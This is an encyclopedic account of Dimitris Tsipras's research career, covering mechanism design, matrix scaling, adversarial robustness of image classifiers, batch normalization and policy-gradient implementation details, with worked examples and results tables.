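# Dimitris Tsipras: career and research, from adversarial robustness at MIT to language models at Stanford and OpenAI

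## Who is Dimitris Tsipras, and what did he work on before machine learning?

Dimitris Tsipras is a Greek computer scientist who works on machine learning. Most of his published research concerns robustness, meaning whether a trained model still gives correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs or when the inputs are unlike its training data. He did most of that work as a doctoral student at MIT under Aleksander Mądry, and later worked on language models at Stanford and OpenAI. His first two papers were on the theory of algorithms and did not involve machine learning.

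Tsipras took a diploma in electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA) before moving to MIT, according to *Dimitris Tsipras*, a short 2020 biography from Meta Research that doesn't date the diploma. He was at MIT by November 2016, since MIT lists a journal article of his from that month among its own. He received a master's degree there in 2017 for the thesis *Faster algorithms for matrix scaling and balancing via convex optimization*, and his doctoral thesis, *Learning Through the Lens of Robustness*, is dated September 2021. Mądry supervised both theses.

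The dates of his later moves are inferred from author lists. His page on dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists a paper with the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant in August 2022 and HELM, Stanford's large evaluation of language models, in November 2022. It then lists OpenAI's system card for its o1 reasoning model in December 2024. So he was probably at Stanford by the middle of 2022 and at OpenAI by the end of 2024.

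### Money burning

Tsipras's first paper, *Efficient Money Burning in General Domains* (2016), appeared at a conference on algorithmic game theory in 2015 and in a journal a year later. He did part of the work while still in Athens. His co-authors were Christos Tzamos, Emmanouil Zampetakis and Dimitris Fotakis, an algorithms researcher at NTUA. Zampetakis followed a similar path out of Greece. According to his homepage, *Manolis Zampetakis*, he worked with Fotakis as an undergraduate at NTUA, then took a doctorate at MIT, and now teaches at Yale.

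The paper is in mechanism design, the study of rules for making group decisions when each person knows how much they value each outcome and may lie about it. The usual way to prevent lying is to use payments. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid never sets the price, nobody gains by bidding anything other than their true value. The payment is not a loss to society, because the seller receives the money.

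Many systems cannot charge money, though. Hartline and Roughgarden pointed out in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning* (2008) that computer systems can usually make service worse instead. For example, a router can delay traffic, and an anti-spam scheme can make the sender's machine do pointless computation before it accepts a message. Such a "payment" changes people's behavior as a price would, but nobody receives it. A queue works the same way, since nobody gains the hours that people spend waiting. The designer then tries to maximize the residual surplus, which is the total value of the outcome minus everything the participants burned to get it.

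Suppose two people want access to a network with room for one, and access is worth 10 to the first and 8 to the second. The auction gives access to the first and burns 8, leaving a residual surplus of 2. A coin toss burns nothing and leaves 9 on average. If the values are 10 and 2, the auction leaves 8 and the coin toss leaves only 6 on average. Hartline and Roughgarden work out that the coin toss does better exactly when the higher value is less than three times the lower one, but the designer does not know the values.

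With more agents, both rules can fail at once. Suppose there are a hundred agents and a hundred outcomes, and each agent values a different outcome. The first agent values theirs at 1, the second at 0.99, and the others at 0.01 each. The auction picks the first outcome but burns 0.99, which leaves 0.01. A lottery over all hundred outcomes leaves about 0.03 on average. Both waste nearly all of the 1 that the best outcome is worth, and so does choosing at random between them.

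Fotakis and colleagues give two randomized mechanisms that avoid this. They apply to a very general setting with *m* possible outcomes, where each agent may put a separate value on every outcome. Both mechanisms are truthful and leave a residual surplus of at least the best achievable total value divided by something proportional to log *m*. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling when the number of outcomes goes from a thousand to a million, but the result does not specify a constant factor that could matter a good deal in practice.

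In general, no one could do much better. Hartline and Roughgarden had already shown that auctions of identical items must incur a loss logarithmic in the number of bidders when payments are burned. This limit applies here because selling one item to *n* bidders is a special case of the general problem, with about *n* outcomes.

The two mechanisms differ in the total value, before payments, of the outcomes they pick. The first may pick an outcome whose total value falls short of the best by a factor of order log *m*. The second stays within a constant factor of the best by optimizing over a restricted set of probability distributions on the outcomes.

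### Matrix scaling

At MIT, Tsipras turned to a problem from numerical computing. He wrote *Matrix Scaling and Balancing via Box Constrained Newton's Method* (2017) with Michael Cohen, Mądry and Adrian Vladu. They presented the paper at FOCS, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, and it became the basis of his master's thesis.

Matrix scaling means multiplying each row and each column of a nonnegative matrix by its own positive factor so that the rows and columns add up to prescribed totals, most often 1. Formally, given a matrix **A**, the task is to find diagonal matrices **X** and **Y** such that **XAY** has those row and column sums. Statisticians have used the procedure for about a century to standardize cross-tabulations, and numerical analysts use it to make systems of linear equations more stable to solve.

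A 2-by-2 case is small enough to do by hand. Let **A** have rows (1, 1) and (1, 4), and let every row and column have to sum to 1. The answer must then have rows (*p*, 1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*, *p*) for some number *p*. Multiplying a row or a column by a constant never changes the product of the two diagonal entries divided by the product of the other two. In **A** that ratio is (1 × 4)/(1 × 1) = 4. So *p*²/(1 − *p*)² = 4, which gives *p* = 2/3. Row factors of 1 and 1/2, with column factors of 2/3 and 1/3, do the job:

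- first row: 1 × 1 × 2/3 = 2/3, and 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3
- second row: 1/2 × 1 × 2/3 = 1/3, and 1/2 × 4 × 1/3 = 2/3

Larger matrices have no such shortcut. The classical method is to divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeat. In the example above, the top left entry goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.714, 0.650 and 0.672, approaching 2/3. The method is easy to program, but researchers took decades to work out how fast it converges, and their speed guarantees get much worse as the required precision rises.

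Cohen and colleagues instead treat the task as finding the lowest point of a convex, bowl-shaped function. Write each row factor as exp(*x*ᵢ) and each column factor as exp(−*y*ⱼ), and let *r*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ be the totals wanted. The function is

*f*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ exp(*x*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ) − Σ *r*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *c*ⱼ*y*ⱼ

The function's slope in the direction of *x*ᵢ is the current sum of row *i* minus its target *r*ᵢ. For each column, the slope is the target minus the current sum. At the function's lowest point every slope is zero, so every row and column sum equals its target.

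Newton's method searches for such a point by fitting a quadratic to the function at the current position, moving to the quadratic's minimum, and repeating. A quadratic approximates an exponential well only at close range, so a long step can make no progress. The paper therefore limits each coordinate to a change of at most 1 per step, which is the "box" in its title. Each row and column factor then changes by at most a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so the entries of the scaled matrix and the curvature of *f* change by at most a factor of *e*². This guarantees that each step closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

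Minimizing a quadratic inside a box can be slow, so the four accept an approximate step that may leave the box by a factor *k*, provided it achieves at least half the improvement available inside. The curvature matrix of *f* is a graph Laplacian, a kind of matrix for which very fast equation solvers already existed. An adapted version of one of these solvers finds such steps with *k* of order log *n* for an *n*-by-*n* matrix.

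The total running time is Õ(*m* log κ log²(1/ε)), where *m* is the number of nonzero entries, κ is the ratio of the largest scaling factor to the smallest, ε is the allowed error, and the tilde hides further logarithmic factors. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation budget below.) The best earlier bound with a logarithmic dependence on the error grew as *n*⁴ for *n* × *n* matrices with no zeros. When *n* is 1,000, *n*⁴ is 10¹² and *m* is 10⁶, ignoring logarithms and constants.

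The first algorithm slows down as κ grows. If all entries in the matrix are positive, κ stays moderate, but zeros can make it exponentially large, and log κ then multiplies the running time by up to about *n*. For those matrices, Cohen and colleagues give a second algorithm, an interior-point method, whose running time grows as *m*^(3/2) and hardly depends on κ. Both algorithms also handle matrix balancing, a related problem in which each row must have the same sum as the matching column.

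Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson independently reached very similar results at the same time. In 2018, other researchers applied the box-constrained Newton step to optimal transport, the problem of finding the cheapest way to move one distribution of mass onto another, in *Towards Optimal Running Times for Optimal Transport*.

*Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022) improved on the interior-point bound with a matrix-scaling algorithm whose running time grows as *m*^(1+o(1)), only slightly faster than *m*. This bound doesn't depend on κ, but it requires that the nonzero entries not be extremely large or small. When κ is moderate, the 2017 box method still has a better bound than the 2022 algorithm.

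### Mądry's group

Mądry came to matrix scaling from graph algorithms. According to his homepage, he earned his doctorate at MIT in 2011, spent a year at Microsoft Research and taught at EPFL until early 2015, when he moved to MIT. He is now on leave at OpenAI. The papers he lists up to 2016 are mostly about network flows, routing and online algorithms. By 2018 most are about machine learning, though he kept publishing on flows until at least 2021, sometimes with Vladu.

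Tsipras and his co-authors posted the matrix-scaling paper in April 2017. He moved into machine learning about two months later. In June he, Mądry and Vladu, joined by Aleksandar Makelov and Ludwig Schmidt, posted a paper on training image classifiers to withstand deliberate attack, which began his research on robustness.

Much of that research was the work of a small, steady team. Set aside his doctoral thesis and the o1 system card, and count the versions of each paper once, and dblp has 22 papers by Tsipras. Mądry is on 19 of them. Three other names recur:

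- Shibani Santurkar wrote 13 papers with him, the first in 2018. She is the only one of the three who was also an author of Stanford's HELM in 2022.
- Logan Engstrom wrote nine. He studied at MIT as an undergraduate and stayed for a doctorate under Mądry; MIT CSAIL's *Logan Engstrom* still had him as a graduate student in December 2025.
- Andrew Ilyas wrote eight. He too went through MIT from first degree to doctorate, before a fellowship at Stanford that began in the fall of 2024, as Stanford Department of Statistics' *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* records. He is now an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Wikipedia's *Andrew Ilyas*, a draft article that an editor turned down for publication in April 2026.

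In January 2020, after most of his robustness papers had come out, Tsipras won a Facebook Fellowship. Meta Research's *Announcing the recipients of the 2020 Facebook Fellowship awards* (2020) reports 1,876 applications for 36 places. The award covered tuition and fees for up to two academic years and included a $42,000 stipend. He was one of two fellows in machine learning. The other, Xinyun Chen of UC Berkeley, co-wrote a survey of attacks on training data with him later that year.

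### What robustness means

The robustness papers rely on a few definitions, which one example can illustrate. If a program that sorts animal photographs by species is tested on 1,000 photographs it has never seen and gets 950 right, its **standard accuracy**, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, is 95%.

An attacker might change the photographs before the program sees them. Without a limit, the attacker could paste in a different animal, so the test needs a **perturbation budget**, usually written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. A common choice is to cap the change to each pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, the attacker can make every pixel up to 8 levels lighter or darker, and a person would hardly notice. The allowed changes form the same kind of box as in the matrix-scaling algorithm, where it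 limited the optimizer's steps.

Suppose the attacker takes a photograph of a cat that the program classifies correctly and changes the pixels within the budget so that the program labels it "dog". The altered photograph is an **adversarial example**, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. If the attacker can do this to 500 of the 950 photographs, the program classifies the other 450 correctly under every allowed change. Its **robust accuracy**, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under the worst change within the budget, is 45%.

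Standard accuracy is easy to measure by running the program and counting its correct answers. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure because there are far too many allowed changes to try them all in search of the worst one. If an attack fails on a photograph, the attack may just have been weak. Accuracy measured by running attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower the measured figure.

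## What did he and Mądry's group find about adversarial examples?

Between June 2017 and May 2019, Tsipras co-wrote several papers on adversarial examples with Mądry and a changing group of colleagues. The earliest gave a method for training image classifiers to resist such examples. Three later papers are about the drawbacks of that resistance and why ordinary classifiers are vulnerable.

### Adversarial training

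Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make its loss small. The loss *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) is a number that grows as the network's output for an input *x* gets further from the correct label *y*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimized the loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

min over θ of **E** [ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

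Here δ is the change to the input, *S* is the set of changes within the perturbation budget, and **E** is the average over the data. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, while the trainer tries to solve the outer minimization. If the whole expression is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the network. Tsipras is fourth of the five authors, who are listed alphabetically.

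Adversarial training, which means training a model on the worst-case altered versions of its training inputs, already existed, and so did min-max formulas of this kind. But earlier researchers mostly made their altered inputs with a single large step. At large budgets, Mądry and colleagues found, a network trained that way learns to handle one narrow kind of alteration and has no resistance to a better attack. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps:

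1. Start from a random point within the budget around the training image.
2. For each pixel, compute whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has gone past the budget, move it back to the edge. (This is the "projection".)
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, then go on to the next images.

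For example, a pixel with an original brightness of 100 and a budget of 8 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack starts at 105 and the loss rises with brightness, a first step of 2 takes the pixel to 107. A second takes it to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

This procedure trains a robust network only if PGD comes close to the true worst case, which isn't guaranteed because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. So the team restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

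They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network's accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack. The same network trained in the ordinary way had 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. The smallest networks, when trained against PGD, gave every image the same label.

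The CIFAR-10 figure has since risen a good deal, though slowly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% at the same budget. Gorton and Lewis wrote in 2025, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, that adversarial training was still the dominant defense.

### How much data a robust classifier needs

Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all of its training images correctly, but only about 47% of the test images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar, Tsipras and two colleagues (2018) asked whether this gap arose because the training set was too small.

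They studied a case simple enough for proofs. Each input has *d* coordinates, and the two classes are clouds of points centered on opposite vectors, θ* and −θ*, whose coordinates are about 1 in size. Random noise with standard deviation σ, of order *d*^(1/4), is added to every coordinate, so any single coordinate is nearly useless for telling the classes apart when *d* is large, but all of them together are very informative. A classifier can learn from just one labeled example. It multiplies a new input by that example coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and uses the sign of the total to decide whether the two belong to the same class. The signal contributes about *d* to the total and the noise largely cancels, so the error is at most 1%.

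An attacker who may shift every coordinate by ε can lower the total by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the example's coordinates. These coordinates are mostly noise, so the damage is about εσ*d*, which exceeds the signal, *d*, once ε is above roughly *d*^(−1/4). Averaging *n* examples reduces the noise to σ/√*n* and the damage to εσ*d*/√*n*, so the signal exceeds the damage if *n* is larger than about ε²σ², which is ε²√*d* up to a constant.

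One example gives good standard accuracy, and about ε²√*d* examples give good robust accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues then prove that any learning algorithm given fewer than a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d* examples has an expected robust error close to one half, which is no better than always guessing the same class. For a fixed ε, good robust accuracy requires about twice as many examples when the input has four times as many coordinates.

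The result depends on the kind of data. If every coordinate is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each one to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding layer to an ordinary network gave it almost the best robustness then known on them at a perturbation budget of 0.1. This helps explain why the 2017 method did so much better on digits than on photographs.

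The extra data need not all be labeled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into a part that measures whether predictions stay the same under attack and a part that measures whether they are correct. Only the second part needs labels, and adding unlabeled images improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can make robust models fall further behind standard ones on unaltered inputs.

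### The accuracy tradeoff

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that making a model robust might reduce its accuracy, even with unlimited data. It is the only one of the four papers with Tsipras as first author, although he, Santurkar and Engstrom are marked as equal contributors among its five authors. dblp still lists the paper's original title, *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness (But There Are Unexpected Benefits)*.

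The proof uses an artificial task in which the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise. The other *d* features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η*y* and variance 1, where η is small.

Let *p* be 0.95, *d* be 10,000 and η be 0.03. The strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03*y* and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, they can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, which makes the sign of their average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the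 strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that *any* classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × *p*/(1 − *p*)

against this attacker. (δ is an error rate here, not a change to an input.) With *p* = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% the limit is 76%.

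The reason is that the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label. Suppose the classifier follows the strong feature in a fraction *q* of the cases where it disagrees with the weak ones. On unaltered inputs they disagree 5% of the time, and the strong feature is then wrong, so following it causes errors on 0.05*q* of inputs. To keep the error rate within 1%, *q* can be at most 0.2. Under attack they disagree 95% of the time, and the strong feature is then right, so the classifier gets 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of inputs right. Going against both kinds of feature when they agree would reduce accuracy more than it increased robustness. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% of inputs right both with and without the attack, exactly what the formula allows.

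The paper also measures the tradeoff on real images. These are its CIFAR-10 results, from a narrower network than the one of 2017:

| Budget (out of 255) | Standard accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

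Ordinary training gave a standard accuracy of 92.20%. Adversarial training could lower standard accuracy, but raised it when there were very few training images, particularly on MNIST. At about the same time, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar trade-off among 18 ImageNet classifiers, where smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate models.

The "unexpected benefits" in the original title concern gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel of an image affects the loss. When drawn as a picture, the gradients of an ordinary network look like noise, while those of an adversarially trained network show the object's edges and outlines, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. When the team attacked robust networks using much larger changes to the image than in training, the altered images often looked to a person like members of another class. They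 argued that because people ignore small pixel changes, a network trained to ignore them too ends up relying on patterns that people can see. They called these experiments exploratory.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) disputed that the tradeoff is inherent in real images. In the artificial task, the two classes overlap once the attacker has moved them. They measured how far apart the classes are in real datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of a test image and a training image from different classes was 0.220 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 out of 255, or 0.031, so altering both images could close at most 0.062 of that gap. The other three datasets were also well separated, apart from a handful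 of duplicate or very noisy pictures.

If all classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust to changes of up to *r*, because the changed input is still within *r* of its own class and at least *r* from every other. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the training methods. Robust networks did much worse on test images than on training images, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap for two methods related to adversarial training.

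This is good evidence that overlapping classes do not cause the tradeoff in these datasets. It doesn't show how to avoid the tradeoff, because the classifier in the proof needs to know the distance to every possible member of each class, not just to the training images. Tsipras and colleagues had already written that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, the best existing models may get some of their accuracy from brittle patterns and lose that accuracy when trained not to use them.

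### Non-robust features

The weak features in that proof were artificial. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for similar features in real photographs. Tsipras is the third of six authors and one of four marked as equal contributors.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the number correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within a set size limit. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with the label. They claim that photographs contain many such features, that classifiers learn them because they help predict the label, and that adversarial examples work by reversing those correlations.

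To test this they built a training set that looks entirely mislabeled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the normal images.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a target class at random, say "cat".
3. Use PGD to alter the image slightly, until the classifier labels it "cat". To a person it still looks like the same dog.
4. Store the altered image with the label "cat", and do the same for every other image.
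5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the stored images, and test it on normal, correctly labeled photographs.

If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new classifier should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine classes, it scored 87.9% against 96.6%. The visible content of the images has almost no connection with their new labels, so the new classifier must have learned from the alterations. The patterns it learned must also be present in normal photographs of cats, or it could not have recognized the cats.

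A harsher version relabels each class as the next one, so that all the dogs, for example, get the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on the visible animal would get every test image wrong. The new classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. Mądry's slides, *Machine Learning*, give 78% for a version with only dogs and cats.

The team also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they changed an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's internal representations of the two matched, then gave the changed image the training image's label. Ordinary training on the resulting set gave 85.4% standard accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy against attacks that were limited in the overall size of the change, not in the change to each pixel. Under the same limit, ordinary training on the original images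 gave 0% robust accuracy, and full adversarial training gave 70.9%. So vulnerability comes at least partly from the data, though filtering the data recovered less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

On this account, adversarial examples made for one network often fool another because both have learned the same non-robust features. Results from five network designs trained on the harsher mislabeled set supported this idea. The designs that learned most from the set were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

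### The Distill discussion

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper in 2019, some from researchers who had repeated and extended the experiments. Ilyas and colleagues addressed three of the points in a revised version.

Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and narrowed their claim to say that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability, possibly among others, and that models will be vulnerable as long as they use these features. They also saw the result as support for their view, since examples that carry no shared features should not transfer.

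Gabriel Goh made the other two points. First, the alterations in the random version might carry traces of robust features, and he found that these could account for a small part of the test accuracy. The harsher version largely avoids this problem because its robust features point to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the formal definition is too loose, because it counts a combination of a robust feature and a useless fragile one as a "useful non-robust feature". Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that a classifier relying on such combinations would have failed their test on normal photographs.

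People may be able to perceive these features to some extent, although the paper suggests they cannot. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical work, describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance for most of the images.

### Superposition

The features account explains what an attacker exploits, but not what inside the network makes the attack possible. Since 2025 two groups have proposed an explanation based on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one slightly activates others. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty others, raising all fifty by 0.1 raises the first feature by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. On normal inputs few features are active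 at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can choose an input that makes many small interferences add up.

Gorton and Lewis, of the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this in toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could check only the effect of adversarial training, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of features. These worked better on robust versions of the classifier, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images did. Gorton and Lewis think the relabeling experiment works because the alterations contain interfering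 combinations of useful features.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) derived the best possible attack on a small artificial network from the arrangement of its features. The attacks that PGD found were close to it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' features were arranged more alike. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and present their explanation as a complement to the 2019 account.

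The evidence from real networks is weaker. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that Stevinson and colleagues measured correlations between attacks and interference in the final layer of deep networks, but did not recover the features inside. They did vary the pressure towards superposition in image classifiers by adding a narrow layer before the final one, and the correlations grew stronger as that layer got narrower. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether changing it would affect the network's robustness.

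## How did his doctoral work turn to testing what models learn?

While working on adversarial examples, Tsipras and others in Mądry's group ran experiments on techniques and test sets that most researchers relied on. They began in 2018 with batch normalization, a standard part of image classifiers, and by 2020 had moved on to ImageNet, the image collection used as the main measure of progress in computer vision.

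### Batch normalization

During training, a network processes images in batches, and each unit in a layer outputs one number per image. Batch normalization shifts and scales each unit's outputs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the batch. For example, outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then multiplies the results by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the technique in 2015, and researchers adopted it because it improved results on ImageNet, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

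Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization works by reducing "internal covariate shift". Each update to the early layers changes the inputs of the later ones, which have to keep adapting. Normalization was supposed to keep those inputs stable.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalization helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 and added random noise after every normalization layer. The mean and spread of the noise changed at each training step, which made the next layer's inputs less stable than in a network without normalization. The noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the unnormalized one. Adding the same noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training at all. Without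 noise, batch normalization raised test accuracy from 80% to 83%.

They also measured the shift by how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it update, which is closer to what matters in training. Networks with batch normalization often had more shift by this measure. In a 25-layer linear network, the gradients before and after the update were almost the same without batch normalization, but nearly uncorrelated when it was used.

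Their own explanation is that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. Each training step follows the gradient at the current point, which is only useful if the gradient stays roughly the same over the whole step. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly 100 times less along a step with batch normalization than without it, so training can safely take larger steps.

Santurkar and colleagues proved part of this. Adding 10 to all four outputs in the example above, or doubling them all, leaves the normalized values unchanged, so it cannot affect the loss. For a batch of *m* images, the theorem is

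‖∇L̂‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × ( ‖∇L‖² − ⟨**1**, ∇L⟩²/*m* − ⟨ŷ, ∇L⟩²/*m* )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to a unit's outputs without normalization, ∇L̂ is the same gradient with normalization, σ is the standard deviation of those outputs, and ŷ is their normalized version. The first subtracted term removes the part of the gradient that would shift all outputs equally, and the second removes the part that would stretch them away from their mean. If γ is much larger than σ, the bound can exceed the original gradient, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a smoother loss. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) restates the result with this kind of condition. The theorem also covers only a single normalization layer at one moment in training.

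Other researchers agreed that covariate shift does not explain why batch normalization works, but they offered different explanations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit to separating the length of a weight vector from its direction, so that training can adjust each independently. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a later account of residual networks, which have shortcuts around blocks of layers. In that account, batch normalization makes these networks rely mostly on the shortcuts early in training, which smooths the loss. This adds a mechanism to the 2018 explanation from Tsipras and his coauthors without contradicting it.

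### Policy gradients

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, for example by making a simulated robot walk. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policy gradient methods let the agent act for a while, then raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The data collected this way become unreliable once the policy has changed a lot, so each update must be small.

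Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015, explicitly limits the average difference between the old and new policies. Its 2017 successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a simpler method called clipping, which removes any further gain in the training objective from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 would not increase the objective further. Researchers widely believed that clipping was why PPO did better than TRPO.

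Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. Tsipras is fourth of the seven authors. The code rescales rewards, for instance, and starts from specially chosen weights. The team could afford to test four of the nine in all 16 combinations, and three of them had a large effect. They then trained at least 80 agents for each setup on simulated robots, with these average rewards:

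| Algorithm | Extra code changes | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The extra changes improved both algorithms on all three robots. On Hopper, they raised the reward by up to about 420, while switching between PPO and TRPO changed it by at most 99. With the changes, TRPO clearly beat PPO on Humanoid.

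Clipping also limits changes to the policy less than its design suggests. Each update starts with the new policy identical to the old one, so clipping has no effect on the first step. If that step goes too far, clipping removes the incentive to go further but doesn't move the policy back. In the experiments, the largest changes in probability regularly exceeded the limit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates the result when it calls PPO without clipping indistinguishable from the full algorithm. On Walker2d, removing clipping reduced the reward by 13%, even though Engstrom and colleagues had searched for the best code changes for that version and used the standard ones for PPO. Later work supports their broader finding that implementation details matter. The survey cites a 2021 study of 250,000 agents that traced most of the variation in results to three such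 details, and a 2022 list of 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the implementation as part of the algorithm.

### How to test a defense

By 2019, researchers had broken most published defenses against adversarial examples soon after they appeared. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote a guide for people who build or review defenses. Tsipras is sixth of the nine authors, who are listed by how much of the text they contributed. Their main advice is:

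- State what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Assume they know how the defense works. Only secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as fresh random numbers, may stay hidden.
- Design new attacks for the particular defense. Some defenses merely distort the gradients that attacks like PGD follow, which leaves the adversarial examples in place for an attack that finds them another way.
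- Check that the results make sense. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and with a very large perturbation budget accuracy should fall to the level of guessing. If an attack that ignores gradients does better than one that uses them, the defense is probably distorting the gradients.
- Combine attacks image by image. If one attack fools the first half of the images and another fools the second half, each alone suggests a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.
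- Release the code and the trained model. Researchers who examined a group of 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

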